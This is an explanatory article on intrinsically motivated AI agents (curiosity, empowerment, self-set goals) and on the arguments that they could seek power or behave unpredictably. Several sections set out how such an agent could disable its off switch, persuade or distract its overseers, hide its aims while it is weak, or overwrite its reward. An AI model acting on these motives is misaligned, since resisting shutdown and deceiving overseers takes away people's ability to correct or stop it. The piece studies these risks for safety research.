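# Self-directed AI agents without human-aligned goals: the safety concerns

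## What a self-directed agent is and how its drives work

A self-directed agent is an artificial system that chooses what to do based on its own drive or goals, without a task set by a person. Researchers have built such agents since the early 1990s, when the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a learning program for encountering things it could not yet predict. This approach is called intrinsic motivation, a term psychologists use for doing something for its own sake. Most of the agents built so far are small and run in simulated mazes, video games or laboratory robots.

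The safety concern is about more capable systems with the same drives, because those drives don't take human interests into account. Some researchers expect such systems to gather power. Others worry mainly about unforeseeable behaviour, and a few think a curious machine would leave people alone or even protect them. There are also proposals to make the agents safe by adding drives and limits, and a more radical proposal to build AI with no goals at all.

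### Agents, rewards and world models

An agent observes an environment and acts in it. The environment can be a maze on a screen or a kitchen seen through a robot's cameras. At each moment $t$, the environment is in some state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$, and a new state $s_{t+1}$ results. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action for each state.

Most agents in this literature learn their policy by reinforcement learning rather than from demonstrations. After each step, the agent receives a number called the reward, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase the total reward over time. Many agents also learn a world model, which predicts the effects of their actions. An agent with a good world model can test a plan by predicting its results before carrying it out, and it can keep the model when the task changes.

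The designer's intentions normally enter through the reward. An extrinsic reward is a training signal for achieving something the designer or user wants, such as a point for reaching the exit of a maze. An intrinsic reward comes from a calculation on the agent's own learning or control, such as how wrong its last prediction was. Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025), in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write the usual combination as

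$$r_t = r^{e}_t + \eta_t\, r^{i}_t$$

where $r^e$ is the extrinsic part, $r^i$ the intrinsic part and $\eta_t$ a weight that can shrink as training goes on. In ordinary engineering the intrinsic part is a helper that gets the agent moving and then fades. If it does not fade, Caron and colleagues warn, it can pull the trained policy away from the best solution to the task. Take the extrinsic part out entirely, and the intrinsic reward is all the agent has to maximise.

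### What "self-directed" and "without human-aligned goals" mean

Autonomy comes in degrees. *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), a paper about robots, places systems that receive a task and find their own way of doing it at the lowest level. Systems further up also set themselves sub-goals. A coding agent built on a language model usually does this by splitting a person's request for a program into steps. The highest level the paper discusses is open-ended learners, which have no particular task and keep acquiring knowledge and skills for as long as they run. Their designers give them only what the paper calls the "meta-task" of learning as much as possible. The paper leaves out human or full autonomy, in which a system would set its own final goals.

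The levels differ in how much the designer's rules determine in advance. A prescriptive rule specifies what the system will do, while a sufficiently general heuristic leaves open which goals the system will set itself and which skills it will develop.

"Self-directed" covers two kinds of agent. The first has a drive fixed by its designer, such as a reward for surprise, and chooses whatever behaviour brings the most reward. The second also chooses its own goals. It might decide to stack two blocks, work at that for a while, then pick something else. An engineer still wrote the procedure it uses to choose, and no agent described in this literature invented its drive from scratch.

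"Lacking human-aligned goals" means that the agent's objective leaves out human interests. This differs from hostility, because a hostile objective would have to include human interests with a negative weight. The formulas below have terms for states, actions, predictions and beliefs, so a person can appear in them only as part of the state, just as a door would. The agent may learn to predict people very well without giving their welfare any weight in its choices.

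### Curiosity: prediction error, learning progress and information gain

Curiosity is the family of intrinsic rewards for meeting or learning what the agent cannot yet predict. The oldest member simply rewards the agent for being wrong. The world model predicts the next state, the agent acts, the true next state arrives, and the reward is the distance between the two:

$$r^{i}_t = \lVert \hat{s}_{t+1} - s_{t+1} \rVert$$

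Here $\hat{s}_{t+1}$ is the prediction. The model then trains on what just happened, so a second visit to the same state usually brings a smaller error and a smaller reward. The policy therefore shifts towards states the model still predicts badly.

On camera images, raw pixel distance is a poor measure of prediction error because every flickering pixel adds to it. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) instead measures the error in learned features. A second network learns these features by inferring which action the agent took from the images before and after it. This training keeps the features that bear on the agent's actions and drops much of the rest, such as leaves moving in the wind.

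An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck on randomness. It keeps watching a television showing static because it can never predict the picture, so the error stays high. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Learned features only partly solve it. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) recounts a demonstration in which researchers gave the agent a remote control for the television. The agent got stuck again because its own actions now produced the unpredictable picture.

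The first remedy was to reward learning progress, the amount by which the error shrinks. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, describe the one-step version, which compares two errors on the same transition:

$$r^{i}_t = e_{\text{before}} - e_{\text{after}}$$

Here $e_{\text{before}}$ is the world model's prediction error before it takes a training step on that transition, and $e_{\text{after}}$ is its error afterwards. The reward is large when there is something to learn, because the step reduces the error, but the step reduces it very little on static.

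Bhaskara and Wang criticize this measure for being noisy, because it rests on a single outcome, and for covering only the latest transition, which lets the model get worse at what it learned earlier without any loss of reward. They start instead from the improvement in error summed over everything the agent has visited. Computing that sum at every step would take far too much computation, but if late rewards count as much as early ones, it reduces to the current error minus the error that would be left after unlimited training. A second network, the critic, estimates that remaining error. The older drives are special cases. Setting the remaining error to zero gives the prediction-error reward, and replacing it with the error after one training step gives learning progress.

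In a simulated grid with both learnable and random regions, their agent learned faster and ended with a more accurate world model than agents rewarded for raw error or for visiting rarely seen places. The grid was kept minimal to isolate the effect of the reward, so the experiment does not show how well the critic would do on a robot's camera feed.

Information gain takes a different route to the same end. The agent does not keep one world model but a belief, a probability distribution over many candidate models $\theta$, and the reward is how much an observation changes that belief. *VIME* (2016), an early system of this kind, used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another:

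$$r^{i}_t = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\theta \mid h_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) \,\big\Vert\, p(\theta \mid h_t)\big)$$

with $h_t$ standing for everything the agent has seen so far. (Usage varies. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022) calls this change of belief "surprise", a word that elsewhere often means prediction error.)

The formula works only after the fact, once $s_{t+1}$ is in. To plan ahead, the agent needs the gain it can expect from an action, which Caron and colleagues derive as

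$$\mathrm{EIG}(s,a) = H\big[p(s' \mid s,a)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\Big[H\big[p(s' \mid s,a,\theta)\big]\Big]$$

$H$ is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The first term is the total uncertainty about the next state $s'$. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the agent knew which model was right. The difference is the uncertainty that experience can remove. Maintaining exact beliefs over large neural networks takes too much computation, so a common shortcut is to train several world models and reward the agent for going where their predictions differ.

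Caron and colleagues also prove that the information-gain reward goes to zero as data accumulate, assuming a particular kind of noise and a starting belief that does not rule out the truth. There is no such guarantee for prediction error. But the proof only describes what happens in the limit. The reward shrinks more slowly when the environment has many dimensions or behaves irregularly, so an agent in a rich environment could stay curious for a long time.

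Suppose a screen shows fair coin flips, with heads as 1 and tails as 0, and the world model predicts a number between them. Any prediction will be off by one half on average. A prediction of 0.9, for example, is off by 0.1 on heads and 0.9 on tails. The average prediction-error reward is therefore the same on the millionth flip as on the first.

Suppose an agent rewarded for information gain starts out treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely. The first flip gives it 0.28 bits of information on average. After 100 flips, half of them heads, the next flip gives it about 0.007 bits on average, and after 1,000, about 0.0007. The flips are still as unpredictable as they were at the start, but the agent has learned this, so watching more of them earns it almost no reward.

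Learning progress only approximates this behaviour. After each update, a model trained with a fixed step size fits the latest flip slightly better, so a small reward remains unless the steps shrink.

The software demonstration *AIXIjs* (2017) includes an experiment in which a tile beside the agent's starting square emits random signals. Two agents rewarded for improbable observations stopped exploring and watched the tile constantly. A third, rewarded for changes in its own beliefs, ignored the tile and explored the grid. Agents driven only by curiosity have also behaved oddly in video games.

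### Empowerment: keeping options open

A corkscrew is worth owning even for someone with no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use that example to introduce a drive that has to do with control and options. Empowerment is the largest amount of information an agent's actions can carry into what it later observes:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s_t) = \max_{p(a)} I(A_t ; S_{t+1} \mid s_t)$$

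$I$ is mutual information, which here measures how much, in bits, an onlooker who sees only the agent's sensor reading after an action learns about which action the agent took. The onlooker learns a lot if every action leads to a different reading, and nothing if all actions lead to the same reading or the outcome is random whatever the agent does. The maximum is taken over every way of choosing actions, so the quantity describes what the agent could do from its present state, regardless of what it is about to do. A longer version replaces the single action with a sequence of $n$ actions and uses the sensor reading at the end.

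When nothing is random, the formula collapses to the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Salge and colleagues illustrate it with an agent in a grid that can move north, east, south or west, or stay put, and whose sensor reports its position. Counting cells gives these values:

| Position | Cells within reach, one step | Empowerment, one step | Cells within reach, two steps | Empowerment, two steps |
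|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against one wall | 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| In a sealed cell | 1 | log₂ 1 = 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

In the corner, two of the four moves hit a wall and have the same result as staying put, so the five actions produce only three outcomes. In the sealed cell, all five produce the same outcome. An agent that prefers states of higher empowerment will move from corners to open floor and avoid places it cannot leave. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death and think the drive gives the agent a natural aversion to it. Arguments about power-seeking start from this aversion.

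*Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) states that influence adds to an agent's empowerment only to the extent that the agent can observe it. Someone therefore has to decide what the agent's sensor covers. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) represents that decision as a separate matrix, which selects the parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. Changing the matrix changes how the agent behaves, even though the drive stays the same.

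Empowerment also differs from curiosity. Salge and colleagues say it is not designed for exploring. A familiar place with many options scores as high as a new place with the same options. The coin-flip screen adds nothing to the score because the agent's actions don't affect the flips.

The measure appeals to researchers because the same formula applies to money in a bank account, rank in a troop of chimpanzees and the sugar around a bacterium. However, it can require a lot of computation. An agent with five actions that looks ten steps ahead has nearly ten million action sequences to consider, so practical systems approximate the measure.

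### Agents that propose their own goals

An autotelic agent (from the Greek for "self" and "end") invents its own goals and rewards itself for reaching them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description of what to achieve, paired with a function that measures the agent's progress. The description can be a set of coordinates, an image or a sentence such as "put the cylinder in the drawer". The agent's policy takes both the goal and the current state as input, so one network can serve many goals. The paper's general algorithm repeats the following loop.

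1. The agent observes the situation it is in.
2. A sampling rule proposes a goal.
3. The policy acts with that goal as input, and a memory stores everything that happens.
4. The agent's own goal-achievement function scores the result. It can also rescore old attempts against other goals. An attempt that knocked the cylinder off the table failed at "cylinder in the drawer" but is a perfectly good example of "cylinder on the floor".
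5. The agent updates its policy with these scores. It can also revise its way of describing goals, the scoring function and the sampling rule, and then it draws the next goal.

The rule for sampling goals strongly affects what the agent learns. One popular rule favours goals at which the agent is improving fastest, so it drops those it has mastered and those it cannot do at all. *Automatic Exploration of Textual Environments with Language-Conditioned Autotelic Agents* (Teodorescu and Yuan, 2022) describes the result as a self-made curriculum that runs from easy goals to harder ones until the agent has mastered every skill within its reach.

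With an ordinary task reward, a person defines what counts as success, but a self-directed agent judges success by its own function, which in more advanced designs changes as the agent learns. Designs differ in how much the agent decides. In the simplest, engineers supply the possible goals and the scoring, and the agent only chooses among the goals.

Whether a system counts as self-directed sometimes depends on what we include in the agent. Colas and colleagues give the example of Agent57, a game-playing system with a selector that sets how to weigh intrinsic against extrinsic reward at the start of each episode. Its developers treated the selector as a training device outside the agent, but if it is counted as part of the agent, Agent57 chooses its own goals.

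"Open-ended" is a related term with a different meaning. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended if what it produces is both novel and learnable to some observer. The output is novel if there is always something harder to predict further along, and learnable if seeing more of the past makes what comes next easier to predict. A television showing static isn't open-ended because, once the observer has learned that the picture is random, nothing new ever comes. A television that keeps jumping to arbitrary channels isn't open-ended either, because past channels don't help predict the next one.

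The definition of open-endedness doesn't specify where a system's goals come from. One of the main examples Hughes and colleagues give is AlphaGo, the Go program that kept finding strategies new to human experts, though it was rewarded for winning games. A system can thus be open-ended without being self-directed. A curious agent in a small maze is self-directed but not open-ended, because it soon stops doing anything new.

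### Why researchers want these drives

The most common reason is sparse reward. If a maze gives a point only at the exit, an agent that moves at random gets zero reward nearly all the time, so its learning algorithm has nothing to learn from. If only one sequence of 20 moves reaches the exit and each move has five options, random play would find it about once in 95 trillion attempts. A reward for novelty or information gives the agent something to improve on before it finds the exit.

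The designer may also not know the task yet. An agent that has spent its training building a world model and skills may learn a later task faster than one that starts from scratch. Colas and colleagues list the speed of this later learning as one way to evaluate autotelic agents, since nobody can grade them on a task they never received.

The designers of a household robot cannot list every kitchen it will work in or every request it will get. Van Lier and colleagues expect open-ended learning to help where tasks are vaguely specified or the surroundings are unknown or changing, because the robot can acquire skills that nobody planned for. They also say that this kind of autonomy is still far from the needs of applied robotics, where most machines serve one specific purpose. Still, real robots had already acquired skills this way before 2020, including locomotion, the handling of soft objects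 and nested tool use, according to the survey by Colas and colleagues.

As of 2026, these drives are mainly research tools. Bhaskara and Wang tested theirs in a simulated grid, and Caron and colleagues worked on sparse-reward and purely exploratory problems, aiming to learn from less data.

Language models learn some sense of what people find interesting from the large amount of human writing they are trained on, so they can propose goals and judge whether a result is worth pursuing. An agent with only a novelty bonus lacks this sense. Hughes and colleagues count among the early results a system that worked its way through the tools and materials of the video game Minecraft. In 2024 they also argued that language models on their own were not yet open-ended, and urged researchers to combine them with open-ended search. Most language-model agents that people use at work still start from a request,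 so they count as systems with an assigned task, even if they choose the steps freely.

### What loss of control means

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct a system (change its objective or behaviour), contain it (limit its access and effects) or stop it (end its operation).

Designers of self-directed agents give up some control from the start, but far from all of it. Van Lier and colleagues write that high levels of autonomy entail giving up control over what a robot can learn, what goals it might pursue and how it carries out the tasks people set. Designers who choose to specify less can still keep every means of stepping in later. A household robot that spends the night emptying the cupboards to find out what is in them has surprised its owner and may have broken some crockery. The owner has lost control of it only if the off switch no longer works, a locked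 door no longer keeps it in and retraining no longer changes what it does.

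## The view that seeking control leads to seeking power

A robot that empties the cupboards out of curiosity is only a nuisance, but some researchers expect that a much more capable one would also keep its owner away from the off switch, even though its drive has nothing to do with switches or owners. They usually argue that power, meaning the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, helps with almost any goal. The argument is shorter for empowerment-driven agents, because control is already their goal.

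### Power as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, describes a powerful robot whose only goal is to win chess games. It can't win games while unplugged, so it would give a very low score to any action that lets someone unplug it. Omohundro predicts that, unless its designers had been very careful, the robot would resist being unplugged, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. It would do this without malice, but its goal gives it no reason to care whom it harms. He also doubts that barriers would hold for long. For example, if designers gave the robot an aversion to changing its own code, it might build a second program to do the forbidden computation.

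Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. The word is confusing next to curiosity and empowerment, which designers build in on purpose. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, prefers the term "instrumental goals" for things an agent seeks because they help with other goals. He points out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

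Omohundro (2013) argues in *Rational agents have universal drives* that agents have reason to seek physical and computational resources, because most goals require them and having more usually allows a better result. Bostrom generalizes the argument with two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so a very intelligent machine might care only about calculating the decimals of pi. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, some things raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

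The same reasoning carries over to a curious agent and an empowerment-driven one:

| What the agent gains from | Calculating pi | Curiosity | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying on | It calculates no digits while off | It learns nothing while off | It can affect nothing while off |
| Knowledge | It finds faster methods | Knowledge is what it is after | It finds out which actions have which effects |
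| Resources | It can run more processors | It can run more experiments | It can bring about more outcomes |
| Keeping its present objective | A new objective might end the calculation | A new objective might end the exploring | A new objective might let its options shrink |

A curious agent seems more intrusive than the pi calculator in seeking knowledge. In standard decision theory, information is worth the improvement it brings to an agent's decisions, so, as Bostrom notes, facts that will never affect a decision are worth nothing. The pi calculator therefore has no use for the contents of a locked filing cabinet unless they bear on its calculation, whereas a curious agent is rewarded for learning them even if they have no other use.

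An agent that invents its own goals has an extra reason to gather general-purpose resources, since it doesn't yet know what it will try next. Whether it acts on that reason depends on how far ahead it plans. If its training rewards only progress on its current goal, its later goals don't affect what it does.

Bostrom argues that an agent with a modest goal may still seek more resources. His example is an agent that has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent keeps checking as long as nothing else it could do is worth more. He accepts that an agent may leave resources alone if it can't collect them easily or if it has rivals as strong as itself. He also thinks the thesis predicts only intermediate goals, not specific actions, because a superintelligent agent might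 find plans that nobody had thought of.

An AI's good behaviour in the meantime offers little reassurance. Bostrom's pi calculator might cooperate with people as long as cooperation produced the most digits, but it would stop as soon as it expected to produce more by destroying them.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) restate the argument as it applies to systems trained by today's methods. Among the goals that help an agent achieve almost any other goal, they list self-preservation and knowledge and control of its environment, which includes people. They argue that an agent that benefits from staying on has to stop people from turning it off. It remains at risk as long as they could do so later, so it gains from ending its dependence on them and, in the extreme case, from eliminating them. While it is weaker than people, its best course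 is to hide its aims and appear cooperative. A bargain might hold during that time, but Bengio and colleagues expect it to last only until the agent no longer needs it.

Bengio and colleagues also think the reward itself could lead an agent to take control. The reward is a number in a computer's memory, and an agent that understood this could earn more by overwriting the number than by doing anything else. It would then only have to keep the computer running and keep people away from it. Bengio and colleagues are discussing rewards that people set, but an intrinsic reward is also a number in memory. Omohundro proposes defining the goal by what happens in the world, such as games actually won, rather than by a counter inside the machine. That looks harder to do for curiosity, which is about the state of the agent's own model.

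All of this assumes an agent that looks well ahead, understands that people can turn it off and has some way to stop them. A curious agent in a simulated maze usually has no off switch in its world. Bengio and colleagues concede that the likelihood of a catastrophe is very hard to estimate, and they call for caution, and for AI without goals, because of how severe one would be. Other researchers have formalized the convergence thesis in theorems about optimal agents, and the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow has used decision theory to examine whether the thesis is true.

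### Control as the goal itself

An empowerment-driven agent has reason to seek power even if it has no other goal, because the quantity it maximises is close to a measure of power.

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from an experiment. Suppose an agent can cause four distinguishable outcomes, which gives it log₂ 4 = 2 bits of empowerment. Now add a person who may switch the agent off before it acts. The chance of this is 0.25, whatever action the agent has chosen, and its sensor reading shows clearly that it was off. In a quarter of cases the reading then reveals nothing about the agent's choice. In the rest it reveals the full 2 bits:

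$$\mathfrak{E} = (1 - 0.25) \times \log_2 4 = 0.75 \times 2 = 1.5 \text{ bits}$$

Disabling the switch restores the agent's empowerment to 2 bits. An agent that moves towards states of higher empowerment will therefore disable the switch if it can, even though its objective doesn't include a switch or a person. In the formula, the person is only a source of unreliability. A motor that failed a quarter of the time would reduce the agent's empowerment by the same half bit, so the agent has as much reason to disable the switch as it would have to repair the motor.

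Other versions of the example give these values:

| Situation | Empowerment |
|---|---|
| Four outcomes, switch works | 1.5 bits |
| Four outcomes, chance of switch-off cut to 0.125 | 1.75 bits |
| Four outcomes, switch disabled | 2 bits |
| Seven outcomes, switch works | 2.11 bits |
| Seven outcomes, switch disabled | 2.81 bits |

Anything that makes the person less likely to use the switch raises the agent's score, including distracting or persuading them. Giving the agent more possible outcomes doesn't remove this incentive. It scores higher with seven outcomes and a working switch than with four outcomes and no switch, but disabling the switch adds 0.7 bits when there are seven outcomes, compared with 0.5 when there are four.

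The person could also be more predictable, using the switch every time the agent takes one particular action and never otherwise. Over a single step the agent loses nothing, because "off" is one of four distinguishable results. Over two steps, with four actions at each step and a different result for every sequence, an agent without a switch has 16 possible results, or 4 bits. An agent with the switch has only 13, or 3.70 bits, because the three permitted first actions lead to 12 results and the forbidden one leads only to "off". A switch that people use rarely and predictably still gives the agent an incentive to disable it, though a smaller one.

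This can affect behaviour only if the agent has learned what the switch does and has some way to disable it. Seeking control also need not lead to grand ambitions. Contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, have pointed out that an agent in a text environment could control nearly everything it observes by using a command that repeats its input. Such an agent could do this without taking anything from anyone, but it would still lose a quarter of its score to the switch.

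The argument also applies to agents driven by curiosity, but less strongly. Suppose an agent expects to gain 10 bits of information from an experiment, and there is a 0.25 chance that someone switches it off before the experiment starts. Its expected gain falls to 7.5 bits, so it also benefits from disabling the switch. This incentive shrinks as the agent runs out of things to learn, whereas the empowerment-driven agent keeps its half-bit incentive.

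### An attempted proof for ideal agents

Hayashi and Takahashi (2025), in *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, try to extend the direct argument to ideal agents in general, including those that pursue an ordinary reward. They start from AIXI, a mathematical ideal that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter devised and that no real computer can run. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could generate, weighs each against its observations so far, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

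Self-AIXI is a version of AIXI that learns instead of searching exhaustively. It predicts its own future behaviour using a weighted mix of candidate policies, written $\zeta$, and chooses the action that looks best given that prediction. Under suitable conditions, its performance approaches AIXI's. Hayashi and Takahashi use a term that measures how far $\zeta$ is from the optimal policy $\pi^*$, and they interpret reducing this term as increasing empowerment. They present the term as an established part of Self-AIXI, but their appendix shows that they add it themselves. Setting its weight to zero recovers the original agent.

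Their derivation uses a common way of approximating empowerment. Researchers train a second model to guess from the outcome which actions the agent took. Better guesses give a higher estimate, which can't exceed the true value:

$$\hat{\mathfrak{E}} = \mathfrak{E} - D$$

Here $\hat{\mathfrak{E}}$ is the estimate and $D$ is the divergence between the model's guesses and the true probabilities of the actions given the outcome. Hayashi and Takahashi equate the true probabilities with $\pi^*$ and the guesses with $\zeta$, so $D$ becomes the divergence between the optimal policy and the learned one. As Self-AIXI learns, $\zeta$ approaches $\pi^*$ and $D$ goes to zero. Hayashi and Takahashi conclude that an optimal agent maximises empowerment.

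This doesn't follow, because when $D$ shrinks, the estimate only gets closer to a true value that has stayed the same. The agent with the working switch has an empowerment of 1.5 bits. If its guesses are poor and $D$ is 0.4 bits, the estimate is 1.1 bits. After training, $D$ is zero and the estimate is 1.5 bits, but the person is still as likely as before to switch the agent off. The agent would have to disable the switch to reach 2 bits, and reducing $D$ doesn't favour doing that. The maximum in Hayashi and Takahashi's equation is over possible guessing models, not over the agent's actions.

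The two distances are also probably not the same. A guess about past actions uses the outcome, which isn't available when a policy picks an action. The agent in the switch example also reaches its full 2 bits only if it picks all four outcomes equally often, whereas an optimal policy favours whichever action brings the most reward. The added term's weight is positive in most of the paper but negative in one passage of the appendix. With a positive weight, the rule as written favours actions that $\zeta$ overrates, which is the opposite of its stated purpose.

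Hayashi and Takahashi observe that maximising reward often requires the agent to reach states in which it has more control. That may well be true, but it restates the instrumental argument.

Hayashi and Takahashi also claim that curiosity alone can produce power-seeking. They first argue that AIXI's way of choosing actions is equivalent to minimising expected free energy, a quantity from active inference, a theory in which agents act partly to reduce their uncertainty. They then describe an agent choosing between two regions with the same short-term reward. The first region offers many possible actions and is partly known to the agent, while the second offers fewer actions and less information. An agent interested only in the short-term reward might be indifferent, but an empowerment-seeking agent prefers the first region. Hayashi and Takahashi extend the worry to an AI scientist that pursues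 truth purely out of curiosity.

The example is about an agent that seeks empowerment. The paper treats curiosity as nearly the same thing, but an agent that only seeks to learn would choose an unfamiliar room with one exit over a familiar hall with twenty. An AI scientist might still gather laboratories and computing time, and resist interruptions, because doing so helps its research. That worry is plausible, but it again treats power as a means to something else.

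Even the claim that Self-AIXI comes to match AIXI depends on idealised conditions. The true environment must be among those the agent considers from the start, and the two agents match only in the limit of endless experience, so the result gives little information about an agent's early behaviour. Hayashi and Takahashi also assume unlimited computation and memory, and an agent that can approximate empowerment efficiently. They report no experiments. The off-switch calculation doesn't depend on their derivation, but it applies only to agents that have empowerment as their objective.

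### Different goals, similar first moves

Contributors to the Alignment Forum and its sister site LessWrong have argued for the related claim that agents with varied long-term goals will at first act as if they were maximising empowerment. If a goal lies far enough in the future, the best early moves depend little on what the goal is. A student who hopes to run a hospital in thirty years and one who hopes to sail round the world would both do well to stay healthy, save money and learn things before their plans diverge.

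Proponents cite human evolution. People reproduce many years after birth, and in the meantime they pursue knowledge, wealth and status, which help with nearly everything. On this view, agents seek empowerment when their goals are too distant to plan for directly. Some therefore argue for building machines that maximise people's empowerment instead of the machines' own. The same reasoning implies that an agent's early behaviour reveals little about its goals, since an agent that serves people and one that is indifferent to them would both begin by gathering knowledge and resources.

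The experimental support is indirect. In simple grid worlds, agents whose reward approximated empowerment have learned to move to the middle of rooms, use keys and escape predators. Seeking empowerment can therefore produce sensible behaviour, but these experiments don't show whether agents with other goals behave the same way.

The claim is also stronger than Bostrom's, because empowerment counts every distinguishable outcome, useful or not. A machine that calculates pi would gain about 10 bits of empowerment from being able to paint itself any of a thousand colours, but this would not help it calculate pi. The time horizon also matters, because an agent whose goal expires this afternoon has no use for options it could only exercise next year.

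## The view that the main danger is unpredictability

Some researchers think a self-directed agent could do serious damage without seeking control of anything, because nobody can predict what it will learn or do. If an agent is expected to seek power, people can watch for signs such as attempts to disable the off switch. These researchers doubt that people would know what to look for in an unpredictable agent. Most of them have in mind open-ended systems, which keep producing things that are new to an observer. The argument matters most for agents that keep learning in rich surroundings, since a curious agent in a small maze soon stops surprising anyone.

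### What designers hope for, what the search rewards and what agents want

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, approach the problem from artificial life, a field that tries to reproduce the inventiveness of biological evolution in software. In ordinary machine learning, a designer writes down the desired result and an algorithm optimises for it. In open-ended search, the designer sets up conditions in which interesting things might emerge, then waits to see what does. Ecoffet and colleagues distinguish three levels in such a search and use evolution as their example:

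| Level | Meaning | In the case of evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal objective | What the designer hopes for, including that nobody comes to harm | Beneficial general intelligence |
| Explicit incentives | What the search actually rewards | Surviving and reproducing |
| Agent incentives | What the resulting agents try to get | Food, sex and many other things |

Evolution had no designer, so the first entry is a pretence for the sake of the comparison.

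Even in ordinary machine learning, the explicit incentives can differ from the ideal objective. A robotic vacuum cleaner rewarded for collecting dirt might learn to puncture its own bag and collect the same dirt again. Someone who wants an accurate classifier can at least reward accuracy, but in open-ended search the incentive is only a guess about which conditions will lead to good results. A researcher who hopes for general intelligence might build a world where programs compete to survive, because such competition once led to human intelligence. That world would reward programs for surviving, whether or not they were intelligent or benefited anyone. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy, who sets the rules and leaves others to make the products.

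Agents that learn for themselves can also come to want things their designers didn't intend. People generally want things that used to lead to descendants, rather than as many descendants as possible, and these wants persist when circumstances change. Hunger helped our ancestors get enough energy, but in rich countries obesity and drug addiction now kill more people than starvation does. Contraception lets people have sex without reproducing. An artificial agent could similarly learn to want things that led to reward during training but have different results afterwards. A designer who hopes a curious robot will learn useful skills may reward it for prediction error and end up with a robot that heads for anything that moves.

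Safety researchers usually treat this second gap as a failure, but Ecoffet and colleagues think it can be desirable. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, and people then used it to question their desires and build institutions with other aims. A society that cared only about reproduction would have no use for much of what people value, such as justice or intellectual work. Ecoffet and colleagues conclude that nearly everything of moral worth arose because people departed from evolution's incentives. If a designer has only guessed at the right incentives, it may be better for the agents to depart from them.

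But humans are judging this case by human values. An artificial agent that outgrew its incentives might approve of its new aims just as strongly, but its approval would not be evidence that humans would approve of them. Ecoffet and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether such agents would recognise the moral worth of people. They suggest that the answer may depend partly on whether moral realism, the view that ethical rules can be objectively true, is correct. If it is, agents might be more likely to reason their way to the rules that people accept.

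### The tension between creativity and control

Ecoffet and colleagues describe two imaginary societies trying to develop the same technology. In one, scientists study whatever interests them and publish everything. In the other, a central agency decides what they work on and restricts what they share. The agency would probably slow progress a great deal, but the open society might also discover and publish better ways to make biological weapons. Ecoffet and colleagues don't claim to know the best arrangement between these extremes, and they see the same problem in open-ended search, where restrictions make a search safer but less likely to find what its designer couldn't have specified.

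Their evidence on whether people can steer such processes is mixed. Breeders turned wolves into dogs and tamed foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc without solving the problem they were meant to solve. One likely reason is that the fox breeders chose the parents of every generation, whereas nobody could supervise the toads after their release.

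Ecoffet and colleagues propose measuring how much control a designer has over an open-ended search by running it for a fixed time, copying it, and letting the copies continue with different random seeds. If the copies produce very different results, the outcome depends heavily on chance. If the results are similar, a designer could forecast the kind of result to expect, even if not the details.

### A formal argument from novelty

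Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) state this worry mathematically in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. They use Hughes and colleagues' definition, under which a system is open-ended if its output is both novel and learnable to an observer. The system produces a sequence of artifacts $A_1, A_2, \dots$, such as designs, skills or versions of an agent's policy. After seeing the first $t$ artifacts, the observer has a predictive model $M_t$. The loss $L_t(T)$ measures how badly, on average, this model predicts a later artifact $A_T$.

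The output is novel if, for every $t$ and every later $T$, there is a still later $T'$ with

$$L_t(T') > L_t(T)$$

So if the observer stops learning at time $t$, the predictions will always get worse at some later point. The output is learnable if, for all $t < s < T$,

$$L_s(T) < L_t(T)$$

which means that an observer who has seen more of the output makes better predictions about any given later artifact.

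Sheth and colleagues then assume that a higher loss corresponds to a lower predicted probability, and argue that there will therefore always be future artifacts that the observer considered less likely than earlier ones. Unpredictability is thus part of what makes a system open-ended, and it makes harm harder to foresee. Their example is a system that makes scientific discoveries. Many may be harmless, but one could make it possible to create a dangerous biological agent, and nobody could tell at the start which discoveries the system would make.

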